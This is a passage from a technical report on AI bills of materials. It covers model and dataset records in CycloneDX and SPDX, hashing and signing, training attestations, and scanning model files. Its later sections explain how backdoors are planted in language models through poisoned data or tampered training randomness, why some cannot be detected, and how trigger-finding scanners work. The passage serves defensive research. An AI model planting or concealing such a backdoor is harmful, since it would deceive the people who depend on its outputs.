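For the adapter, the shop could instead register a prefix for its own internal model numbers and store them as extra properties. CycloneDX also accepts OmniBOR and Software Heritage identifiers, which anyone can compute from a file's contents. These are better if the shop shares the adapter, because a recipient can recompute the identifier and check that it matches.

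### Hashing weights in many files

Qwen-7B's weights are split across eight files, and its repository also holds configuration files and the Python code for its tokeniser. OWASP's guide gives each file its own entry inside the model's entry, then declares the assembly complete, which means that any file not listed is not part of the model.

The shop should put a hash in each file's entry. Listing all eight hashes in the model's own `hashes` list would be much less useful, because each item there holds only an algorithm and a value, and can't identify the file it belongs to. The guide also labels weight files as datasets, so a search for training data would return the weights too. Using the plain `file` type avoids that.

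Some customers will want a single hash for the entire model. One way is to hash every file, list the file names and hashes in order of file name, and hash the list. Two companies will get different hashes for the same files unless they format the list identically. Under CycloneDX, the supplier chooses the method. SPDX includes one from its earlier versions, the "package verification code", which sorts the files' hashes, joins them and hashes the result.

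### Quantised, merged and distilled models

Developers often publish altered copies of a model, such as quantised copies, which store the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. Every number in the file may change, so the original's hash can't be used to identify the copy. The copy needs its own entry in the record, with its own hash and the original listed as its ancestor. Qwen offers several quantised versions of one model in a single repository, and OWASP distinguishes them by adding the file name to the purl after a `#`.

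Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a new set, for example by averaging them. A CycloneDX record can list all the parents as ancestors, but the proportions and the method have to go in a free-text note. The shop could also merge its adapter into the base model by calculating *W* + *BA* for each layer and saving the results. As with a fully fine-tuned model, the new file would no longer depend on the base model, so only the pedigree would link the two.

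Distillation is harder to classify. A developer trains one model, the student, on answers produced by another, the teacher, but the student contains none of the teacher's weights. OWASP's list of ways to derive a model covers fine-tuning, quantisation, format conversion, pruning and adapters, but not distillation or merging. It is also unclear whether a teacher counts as an ancestor under Ecma's definition.

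The cautious choice for security is to name the teacher model as an ancestor in the record, because the student model may learn undesirable behavior from the teacher's answers. The record should also explain the connection in a note and list the generated answers as a dataset. In SPDX, the teacher would have a `generates` relationship to that dataset and the student a `trainedOn` relationship to it. If the teacher was a hosted model, the developer will have no commit or hash for it and can record only its name and the dates of use.

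In CycloneDX, a developer can use the `variants` field to list similar models whose exact relationship to the one being described is unknown. The `descendants` field lists models built from it, but a developer can include only those that exist and are known when writing the record. To find every model built on a bad one, an investigator would have to search the records written by the developers of those later models.

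### Where the G7 elements go

Most of the G7 elements for models and datasets have a place in at least one format, as the table shows. "Text" means a supplier would have to describe the fact in a general-purpose field.

| G7 element | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | | |
| Identifier | `purl`, `cpe` and others | `packageUrl`, `externalIdentifier` |
| Producer | `manufacturer`, one only | `originatedBy`, one or more |
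| Hash | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Lineage | `pedigree` | `descendantOf` |
| Training properties | `approach`; details in `formulation` | `informationAboutTraining`, `hyperparameter` |
| Architecture | `architectureFamily`, `modelArchitecture` | `typeOfModel` |
| Size | Custom property | Text |
| Inputs and outputs | `inputs`, `outputs` | Text |
| Known weaknesses | `technicalLimitations` | `limitation` |
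| **Dataset** | | |
| Collection and origin | Text; `governance` names the owner | `dataCollectionProcess`, `originatedBy` |
| Who labelled it | Text | Text |
| Sensitivity | `classification`, `sensitiveData` | `hasSensitivePersonalInformation`, `confidentialityLevel` |
| Intended use | Text | `intendedUse` |
| Statistical properties | Text or charts | `datasetSize`, `datasetNoise`, `knownBias` |
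| Tools and earlier datasets | `formulation`, `pedigree` | Relationships, `dataPreprocessing` |
| **Both** | | |
| Licence | `licenses` | `hasDeclaredLicense`, `hasConcludedLicense` |

The format has no field for a model's size, although the number of weights is often the first thing people ask about. OWASP works around this with a custom property that has an agreed name. Its example puts the property inside `modelParameters`, where the format does not allow one, so a supplier who copied the example would produce an invalid file. The property belongs on the component itself.

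CycloneDX describes models in more detail than datasets, while SPDX has more fields for data. However, recording a fact in a field does not always make it searchable. SPDX's `dataCollectionProcess` field is free text, so two suppliers could describe the same web crawl in ways that no program would match.

### How the SPDX extension was developed and tested

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers designed the AI and Dataset profiles released with SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. The working group formed in 2021 and met weekly. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, only 20 of whom had attended more than six. The group considered 103 fields and kept 20 for AI, five of them required, and 18 for datasets, six of them required. The paper gives the total as 36, although these figures add up to 38.

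The group cut many fields because practitioners objected to early drafts that tried to cover everything. Most organisations did not keep such detailed information, and a full record for a self-driving car could have run to several gigabytes. So the group replaced a proposed catalogue of biases with one field for known biases. It also merged the separate tracking of AI and data lineage into `dataCollectionProcess`, which made the form easier to complete but harder to search.

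Rajbahadur and colleagues tested the result in four ways. They compared it with regulations and ethical standards, and found that it covered 13 of the 14 items needed to register a high-risk system or its testing under the EU's AI Act, omitting only the parties involved in testing. They also drew 46 requirements from eight studies related to use cases from a CISA-convened group, and found that the result could represent all of them.

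For the third test, they interviewed ten practitioners from outside the working group without showing them the proposed fields. SPDX 3.0 could hold everything the ten asked for except configuration and deployment details, which the group had postponed. Finally, a team at a multinational software company found that the format could supply every answer on the company's internal ethics and legal checklists and 60 per cent of the fields in its existing model cards. When the team wrote records for other developers' models, software could fill in 40 per cent of the fields.

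The first three tests mostly show that the format has a place for each fact. But people who had helped design the format did much of the matching, and a format with general fields for comments and descriptions will pass such a test easily. Rajbahadur and colleagues acknowledge that the good result for medical-device rules depends partly on those fields. The 40 per cent figure is more informative about daily use, because somebody had to find the other 60 per cent by hand or leave it blank. None of the tests checked whether two people would describe the same model in the same way.

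The tests also provide little evidence about systems like the shop's. Rajbahadur and colleagues consider SPDX 3.0 adequate for traditional machine learning but say it urgently needs to change for software built on large general-purpose models, which involves prompts, agents and chains of fine-tuned copies. They planned fields for these in version 3.1. SPDX (2026) published a first release candidate on 26 January, for testing only, and warned that features might still change. According to Bennet's *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (2026), version 3.1 updates both profiles and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76.

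### Choosing a format

Rajbahadur and colleagues, who worked on SPDX, report that organisations tend to prefer SPDX for licences, provenance and governance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security checks. This fits how the two formats are structured. For example, SPDX's explicit relationships would help a company that has to show which data went into which of its hundred models. ISO, the international standards organisation, has included both profiles in the draft revision of its SPDX standard, which may matter to public buyers.

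CycloneDX would work well for the shop, which mainly wants to know whether a flaw in PyTorch affects it. The file is short enough for a small team to read and correct. The format is also widely supported. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* reports that more than 300 tools use it, though many of those may ignore the model fields.

In CycloneDX 1.7, the `formulation` object can describe each step of a training run, with its inputs, outputs, software and hardware. A supplier has to build this description from general-purpose parts, which takes work. Rajbahadur and colleagues criticise CycloneDX for overlooking the complexities of a model's life cycle. Their criticism is too strong for version 1.7, but it is fairer as a comment on how much work the description takes.

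OWASP expected to release CycloneDX 2.0 in autumn 2026 and Ecma to approve it in December. The new version is meant to record more about agents, including which tools an agent may call, where a person must approve an action, and what the agent has been observed doing. The shop could then state that the assistant may call the refund tool but needs approval above a certain amount. OWASP promises that existing records will continue to work, so the shop has no reason to wait for the new version.

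A supplier whose customers want both SPDX and CycloneDX files should keep a master record detailed enough to produce each, because converting one format to the other can lose information. For example, converting an SPDX record to CycloneDX 1.7 would turn the `trainedOn` and `testedOn` links into entries in the same `datasets` list, and converting the file back would not separate them.

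## Generating the record and checking that it is complete and true

The shop could write its AIBOM by hand because it has only one base model, one adapter and one archive of tickets. A company with hundreds of models needs software to do it. Some tools reconstruct the record from what the developer has published, while others run during training and record its inputs and outputs. Reconstruction works for any public model and costs almost nothing, but the record can contain only what the developer disclosed. Recording during training gives much stronger evidence, but only whoever runs the training can do it.

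### Reconstructing a record from a repository

D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *ALOHA*, present a tool of the same name that starts from a model's name on Hugging Face. It works in four steps:

1. It requests the model's metadata and its README file, which contains the model card.
2. It copies the facts it recognises into CycloneDX fields.
3. If the metadata names any datasets, it requests their metadata too and creates a component for each.
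4. It puts the model and its datasets into one JSON file.

Copying information from the model card into the record is the hard part. A model card begins with structured metadata, which a program can read easily, and continues in prose. Hugging Face offers a template for the prose, but few developers follow it. Among the 10,000 most downloaded models, 699 had a section called "Uses", as the template suggests, and 1,189 had one called "Usage". D'Avino and colleagues matched the common variants to the template by hand, but the record still omits facts under unusual headings.

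ALOHA also stores the base model's name as a general-purpose property rather than in `pedigree`. Software that searches only the `pedigree` fields for a bad base model would miss the records ALOHA made.

OWASP's AIBOM Generator does much the same job through a web page or the command line. It reads the repository's metadata, model card, licence, configuration and external links, writes a CycloneDX file and gives it a completeness score out of 100. According to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), the project plans to improve the extraction and the scoring. For companies that prefer SPDX, *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) describes a generator that produces SPDX 3.0 records and accepts plug-ins for a company's own sources.

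D'Avino and colleagues tried ALOHA on 312 models, a random sample of the 1,643 that had at least 100 downloads and 100 likes in February 2025. It found a licence for 91 per cent of them, a dataset for 28 per cent, intended uses for 25 per cent and performance results for 13 per cent. The team then read the model cards to find out why 1,470 fields were empty. The developer had left the information out of the card in 78 per cent of cases, and had put it in a section that ALOHA did not search in the other 22 per cent. Better software could therefore fill about a fifth of the gaps, but only the developers could fill most of the others.

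### What 97,940 generated records contained

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest measurement so far. It used the OWASP tool to generate an AIBOM for each of 97,940 public models, 84 per cent of which generate text. These were the models with more than 100 downloads, about 3 per cent of the 2,942,466 whose details the study collected.

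The tool sorts the fields into five categories, each with a weight. A category's score is its weight multiplied by the share of its fields that are filled. The tool adds up the five scores and then applies a penalty for important gaps: 10 per cent if two or three critical fields are missing, 20 per cent if four or more are, and a further 5 per cent if five or more "important" fields are missing. The average record works out as follows:

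| Category | Weight | Mean share filled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100.00% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| **Total before penalty** | **100** | | **57.0** |

Erfan and colleagues report a mean score of 54.31. If every record had lost 5 per cent, the mean would be about 54.2, so the smallest penalty probably accounts for most of the difference. Scores ranged only from 46.6 to 68.7, and half fell between 50.9 and 58.1.

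Much of the score of 54 out of 100 reflects the generator rather than the developers. The generator fills in all four required fields (the format's name, the format's version, the serial number and the issue number), so a repository with no documentation still earns 20 points.

The metadata score is almost as uninformative. Of the five fields in that category, the generator filled two (the model's purpose and supplier) for practically every model. It never filled the fields for autonomy or compliance with standards, and it filled the field for the model's domain only four times in 97,940 attempts. Nearly every model therefore scored exactly 40 per cent. Thousands of developers working independently would not document their models that uniformly, so the uniform score must come from the generator.

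The same problem affects the model-card category, where seven fields were empty in every record, including intended use, ethical considerations and test metrics. But many developers state the intended use. D'Avino and colleagues counted 343 sections called "Intended use" and 587 called "Intended uses & limitations" among the 10,000 most downloaded models. The OWASP generator evidently did not copy this text into the field that Erfan and colleagues measured, and they acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may affect which fields appear.

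The figures for licences and datasets are more informative about the repositories, because licences and datasets vary from model to model and Hugging Face's structured metadata has a set place for each. The records gave a licence for 71,640 models, or 73 per cent, and a dataset for 38,542, or 39 per cent. The score for basic component information is in effect a licence check, because the numbers are consistent with every record with a licence scoring 85.5 per cent and every record without one scoring 71.5 per cent.

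Some developers document their work much better than others. Of the models whose records linked to a research paper, 65 per cent also named a dataset, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. The records for 18,667 models listed no licence, dataset or paper, and fewer than 3 per cent of those records mentioned any technical limitations. Of all the records, 17 per cent covered limitations and 10 per cent covered safety risks.

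Erfan and colleagues also found that the model-card score correlated most strongly with the final score, at 0.888. This is partly because the model card has the largest weight and two of the other categories hardly vary. The 269 models that shared the top score of 68.7 included many quantised or redistributed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen, so a high score does not mean that the record came from the people who trained the model.

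### A filled field can be wrong

A completeness score counts fields without testing their contents. Almost every record in the large study had a description, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.2 per cent, contained more than placeholder text. Erfan and colleagues compared 100 records with the generator's own score reports, which shows that they copied the scores correctly. Both they and D'Avino and colleagues measured how often a licence was missing, but neither group checked whether the stated licences were correct.

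Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model whose licence forbids commercial use, then labels the result "MIT", a licence that allows almost anything. A generator would copy "MIT" into the record and the score would go up. The developer also supplies the name of the base model, so that is equally easy to get wrong. Neither study reports how often the records named a base model.

A dataset entry can be accurate and still omit important information. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LAION-5B, a public dataset in which a Stanford University investigation found child sexual abuse images. A record that named LAION-5B as the training data would have been true and would have scored as complete, even if it didn't mention these images.

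People who fill in the fields by hand have the same difficulty, even when they are careful. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Johns Hopkins University laboratory designed a detailed AIBOM and tried it on its internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many entries depended on statements by the publisher that the team could not verify, and completing the forms by hand took too much work to continue at scale. The team recommends that each field also record the source type, a link, a confidence level and any notes, and that "Undisclosed by publisher" be an acceptable answer. This is sensible because a person under pressure to complete a form may otherwise guess.

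Running a second generator would catch some mistakes. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which SBOM generators often gave different results for the same software. A buyer can investigate the entries that differ, but matching entries are less informative because two generators that read the same false model card will both repeat it.

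### What hashes, signatures and attestations prove

Cryptography can settle only some questions about a record. The simplest check is to recompute a file's hash and compare it with the recorded one. When Nathanson and colleagues changed one byte in a weight file, their loading program detected the mismatch and did not open the file. But an attacker who can replace both the weights and an unsigned AIBOM can put the new hash in the new AIBOM, and the check will pass.

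To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute a value from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that content. An attestation is a signed statement that a certain step, such as a training run, took place with certain inputs and outputs.

| Check | What success proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
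| Hash of the weights | The file is identical to the one from which somebody computed the hash | The original file, or the hash itself if the record is unsigned |
| Signature on the weights | The holder of a certain key or identity signed these files | The model, if the signer was careless or a thief had the key |
| Signature on the AIBOM | A certain party issued this record and nobody has altered it since | Any statement in the record |
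| Training attestation | The training platform reports that these inputs produced these weights | The inputs, or the platform's honesty |
| Attestation from trusted hardware | The processor confirms which software ran | The inputs, or the hardware |

None of these checks would expose the fraudster's backdoor, because the shop did train the adapter on those tickets. But once the fraud was discovered, an attestation from an independent platform would let an investigator prove which tickets were used to train which adapter without relying on the shop's word.

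### Signing a model

The main effort to make signatures routine is OpenSSF Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation. Its software hashes every file in a model's repository and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The developer then signs the manifest. If two companies both use this method, they also avoid calculating different hashes for the same set of files.

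Private keys are a burden because a company has to store them safely for years. The project's recommended option avoids this by using Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the developer or the training system proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the technology behind many "sign in with" buttons. Sigstore then issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a list that people can add to but can't edit without being detected. A company can monitor the log for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name.

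OpenSSF also supports ordinary key pairs and self-signed certificates, and models of any format or size. A self-signed certificate can contain any name, so the recipient has to obtain it through a channel an impostor could not use. Even with Sigstore, the recipient must decide in advance whose signature to expect. Otherwise a tampered model with a valid signature from a stranger will pass verification.

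Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025, with Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. A formal specification followed in June, when Maruseac (2025), the project's chair, thanked contributors from companies including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Red Hat. The package index still labelled Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, as "alpha". Maruseac recommends checking a signature when a developer uploads a model, when a company chooses it for an application and when someone uses it to build another model. The project planned to add signatures for datasets later.

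This list of supporters is impressive, but it does not show how many published models are signed, and neither of the two measurements of Hugging Face records counted them. The shop should still sign its adapter, which takes little effort, and be prepared for its base model to be unsigned.

### Recording the training as it happens

A signature on finished weights says nothing about how they came to exist. Vandendriessche and colleagues built AIBoMGen, an experimental training platform, so that the record would not depend on the developer's honesty. A training job runs as follows:

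1. The developer submits a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform does not accept the developer's own code.
2. The platform copies the files into a container, an isolated software environment, and runs one of its approved training programs.
3. It notes the software environment, the settings and the use of computing resources.
4. It hashes the inputs and outputs and lists them in a signed attestation. For this it uses in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain.
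5. It writes a CycloneDX AIBOM that refers to the attestation, and signs that too.

Anyone with the platform's public key can then check both signatures and compare a dataset or model with the recorded hashes.

AIBoMGen must ban outside code, because a developer who could run any program during training might falsify the record. The ban is also the platform's main drawback. AIBoMGen handles only classification and numerical prediction, on tables and images, using TensorFlow, so the shop could not use it to train a PyTorch adapter for a language model.

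Producing a record took just under 0.4 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. But the test varied the number of passes through the data and used an ordinary computer with one graphics card, so it does not show how long the platform would need to hash the files of a very large model.

Customers also have to trust whoever operates the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform. If the model's developer ran it instead, customers would again be relying on the developer's word. The researchers also acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in the correct format will pass, because the platform does not check the quality or purpose of the data.

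*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system designed to reduce how much others must trust the operator. It runs training inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps other programs out and can sign a statement of what software it has loaded. The system hashes everything that enters and leaves each stage, from preparing the data to deploying the model, and signs the result with a key generated inside the protected area.

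Each attestation contains the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so they form a chain. The system stores them in a transparency log. To check a model, a verifier confirms the signatures and hashes, then checks the hardware's report on the software that ran, then follows the chain back as far as the verifier's policy requires. This could show that a developer had skipped a filtering stage it had promised.

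Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time in tests that fine-tuned two fairly small kinds of language model, BERT and a model for ranking search results. Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary. They also cite research by Chrapek and colleagues, who fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in trusted environments with an overhead of under 10 per cent. That research is closer to the shop's situation. Neither result is much help in estimating the overhead of training a frontier model across several data centres.

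The hardware assumptions are a bigger obstacle than the cost. The Atlas prototype needs Intel processors with a feature called TDX, but most of the computation in training a large model runs on graphics processors, and support for attesting those was still lacking in early 2025. Atlas also assumes that the hardware has no known flaws, and it excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have found side-channel flaws in Intel's trusted environments before. Excluding physical attacks matters because Atlas is meant to guard against the operator, which has the machine in its building.

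A third system, AICert, would suit the shop better in one respect. According to Vandendriessche and colleagues, it supports fine-tuning inside a fixed container and uses a security chip to tie the settings and the data's hash to the resulting weights. But it produces its own kind of proof file, so the shop would still have to write the CycloneDX record.

TAIBOM, the framework by Safronov and colleagues, addresses a different problem. Separate organisations often supply the data, train the model and run it, so TAIBOM has each sign its own part. The signed description of the weights links to the configuration, training code and datasets, which lets a buyer trace them across company boundaries. A hash can only reveal changes made after signing, so it cannot show whether the data was already poisoned. The paper presents this tracing as a way to assess data for poisoning, but its warning that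 "trusted" does not mean "secure" is more accurate.

TAIBOM leaves two practical problems open. If poisoning is discovered in a dataset after its owner has signed it, the signatures on everything built from it remain valid, and TAIBOM has no procedure yet for withdrawing them. Very large datasets are also slow to sign in full, so the TAIBOM proposal suggests signing a sample. This would detect widespread damage but could easily miss a careful attacker. If a random sample covered 1 per cent of the data's blocks, someone who altered a single block would have a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection.

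Software can also keep a record while a finished model is in use. Radanliev and colleagues built a pipeline for research environments that hold sensitive data. It records which libraries a program loads as it runs, including ones that a scan of the installed files might not connect with the program, and links the hashes of the results to the AIBOM. They report 98.7 per cent reproducibility for a cancer-prediction workflow in a simulated environment. This record is good evidence of what ran, but it cannot show how the model was trained earlier.

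The shop will therefore need to reconstruct part of the record and generate the rest as it works. Its base model is already trained, so it can only reconstruct that part from the repository and mark the gaps. It controls the fine-tuning and can record it without special hardware. Before each run, it should hash the ticket archive and save the settings and the version of the training code. Afterwards, it should hash the adapter and sign the whole record. Its staff would then know which tickets they used, though an outsider would still have to trust the shop.

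### Models behind an interface

If the shop rented a hosted model, it could do very little of this, because it would have no file to hash. The provider could retrain the model, quantise it or change its standing instructions without changing the address or the model's name. Spoczynski and colleagues include among their threats a provider that serves a smaller model than it should. Providers have a motive to do this because smaller models cost less to run.

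Signing the weights would not solve this, because the customer cannot tell whether the provider is using the signed file to generate answers. In an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif argues that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a specific model version and its training data, and describes a method for doing so. Researchers have built experimental systems that use trusted hardware to attest to what a model does when it answers, but customers can benefit only if the provider installs one.

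For now, the AIBOM entry for a hosted model is the provider's description of its service on a given date. The shop should record the address, the exact version name and the dates of use, and ask for a contract that requires the provider to give notice before changing the model. If the shop fine-tunes the model, it can hash the tickets it uploads but will never see the resulting weights.

The shop could also test for changes by sending the model the same 200 old tickets every week, for which staff have already decided the right outcome. Hosted models may word their answers differently each time, so the shop should compare the decisions rather than the wording. If the model offered 31 refunds last week and 45 this week, something has probably changed. The test would probably miss a backdoor.

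### Checking an AIBOM on arrival

Suppose another retailer buys the same assistant from a software company and receives an AIBOM with it. Its staff could check the record in this order:

1. Run the file through a validator for its format, and check the signature against the identity named in the contract. Send the file back if either check fails.
2. Hash every delivered file and compare the results with the record. Ask about any file without an entry, including tokeniser and configuration files.
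3. Make sure that each model entry gives a fixed version, such as a commit, and that each fine-tuned model names its base and its training data. Every gap should say "unknown" or "withheld".
4. For each important entry, note whether it comes from a training platform, a statement by the supplier or a generator that read a model card. A high completeness score is no substitute for this step.
5. Open the base model's repository at the recorded commit and compare its licence and architecture with the record.
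6. If there is a training attestation, confirm that its output hash matches the delivered weights and its input hashes match the listed datasets. Find out who ran the platform.
7. For a hosted model, get the exact version name and the provider's promise of notice in writing, then run the first set of test messages and keep the answers.
8. Give the supplier a dated list of missing entries, and repeat the signature and hash checks with every update.

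## Inspecting the model files, weights and data that the record lists

Even if every hash matches, the signature is valid, and the AIBOM lists every model and dataset, the retailer's assistant could still run an attacker's commands when it starts, or pay a refund to anyone who types a secret phrase. Nathanson and colleagues concluded from their trial that a bill of materials can show which components an AI system contains but not how they combine to create a vulnerability. To find that out, somebody has to inspect the files, the weights and the training data. The tools for inspecting files are much better than those for inspecting weights or training data.

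### Files that run code when a program opens them

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save objects to disk, and PyTorch has long used it for models. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the original object. Some instructions create a number or a list, and others import a function by name and call it with values stored in the file. Libraries use these function calls to rebuild complicated models, but pickle doesn't restrict which functions a file may name, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands while the model is loading.

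Security researchers have warned about this since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Malicious models found on Hugging Face have collected details of the user's machine, stolen passwords and keys, or opened a connection that let the attacker control the machine. Almost all of them used pickle. The paper cites a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year, though that does not show how many there were.

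Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds the weights and a short description of how to arrange them. It has no instruction for calling a function, so a program that opens one only reads data. GGUF, a format designed to load language models quickly, followed in August 2023. It also limits a file to predefined kinds of data.

These formats protect only against code in the weight file. The weights themselves could still contain a backdoor. A repository can also hold Python code next to its safetensors files, as Qwen-7B's does for its tokeniser.

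### How much pickle remains

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of them. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3 per cent. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM were among the publishers.

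Developers of new models seem to be moving away from pickle, but the two figures cannot measure how fast, because the second excludes all older repositories, which people still download in large numbers.

Many repositories hold the same model in both formats, because developers often keep the pickle file after converting it. An AIBOM entry that names only the repository does not show which copy a program opens. The shop's record names `model.safetensors`, but an employee could load the pickle copy by mistake. Nathanson and colleagues tested a simple safeguard, a loading program that accepts only approved formats. It rejected a PyTorch file in an unsafe format.

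### Restricted loading and file scanners

Some models exist only as pickle files. PyTorch has a restricted loader for these files that allows only a short list of functions. It has been the default since version 2.6, so the shop, which runs 2.5.1, has to switch it on. The loader can also have flaws of its own.

The loader's main drawback is that it rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and 219, or 15 per cent, contained a model that the loader would refuse. Some libraries switch the loader off so that their models will load. Kellas and colleagues built an alternative, PickleBall, which analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need and allows only those. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8 per cent of the 252 harmless ones.

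A scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without executing them. Some scanners flag functions that are on a list of dangerous ones, while others flag any function that is not on a list of safe ones. Both approaches can misclassify files because the same function can be harmless in one model and part of an attack in another.

Hugging Face scans uploads and publishes the results. Qin and colleagues found valid results for 8,859 of the files they studied: 5,840 had the label "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 pickle files had no valid result. Users will probably learn to ignore the "caution" label, since about a third of the scanned files carry it.

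The team then ran three scanners on 706 files that it judged harmless, including the 21 "unsafe" ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of them, or 25 per cent. Fickling, which treats unfamiliar functions as suspicious, flagged nearly all 706. ModelScan raised far fewer false alarms but could not scan about 30 per cent of the files.

Scanners also miss attacks. Some malicious files escape because the scanner unpacks them differently from the framework and never reaches the harmful part. Others hide which function they will call. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tracks the effect of each instruction without running it, then assesses how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of 959 harmless ones. If those rates held for all 9,544 pickle files in their survey, DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms and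 PickleScan about 2,400. But the team built both the scanner and the test, which includes a kind of attack they discovered, so DITTO may do less well against new kinds of attack.

The shop can avoid most of this work by using safetensors for both the base model and the adapter.

### Why a backdoor is hard to find in the weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model file, which malware scanners can look for, from harmful behaviour that the model learned in training. A hash check doesn't detect the learned behaviour, because an exact copy of a backdoored model passes it.

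No line of code or single weight contains the trigger, so an engineer can only guess at it by running the model and watching what it does. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their vocabularies often have more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about a billion years.

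It is also unclear what should count as a backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". The post argues that ordinary models are full of such conditional behaviour, so searching for all of it will produce many false alarms. An inspector therefore needs some idea of which behaviour would be harmful. The shop, for example, can look for refunds that its policy does not allow.

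### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some models can contain backdoors that inspection cannot find, even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a model that appears normal but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

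They prove two main results, which differ in what the bank can inspect:

- **The bank can only submit applications and read the decisions.** The company can put a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, by adding a hidden check for a digital signature in the input. Without the key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one application on which the honest and backdoored models disagree. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures.
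- **The bank also has the weights and the training data.** The company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method needs. No efficient test can then tell the backdoored model from an honest one. The proof covers only certain simple models, namely one method called random Fourier features and a type of network with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of them related to those behind modern encryption, are too hard for any efficient program.

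The second result shows that a buyer can have the right data, the right method and the complete weights and still be unable to detect a backdoor, so a training attestation would need to cover the random numbers too. Neither result shows that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model from an inspector who has the weights. The first does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from such an inspector, and the second does not cover large language models.

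An attacker who can only supply training data, like the shop's fraudster, is weaker. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) notes that a backdoor works only if the model can learn the trigger rule from the poisoned examples. A defender with as many examples, each correctly marked as triggering the backdoor or not, could run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

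The proof assumes that the attacker's rule enters training only through the labels (the answers attached to the examples) and that the training inputs resemble those on which the backdoor will later operate. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or choose the random numbers. Its biggest practical limitation is the need for marked examples, which the shop doesn't have until it notices the fraud.

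### Searching open-weight models for backdoors

Researchers at Microsoft have built a scanner that needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger.
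2. It picks out pieces of text that recur in those outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the usual answer.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them greatly changes what the model writes.

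Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time.

The team tested the scanner on two backdoors. One made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected it in 36 of 41 models. The other made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected it in five of six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. For most of the models with the first backdoor, the team also tried two methods from 2025. BAIT tries to reconstruct the output the attacker chose, and ICLScan tests how easily a model accepts a new backdoor placed in its prompt.

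| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
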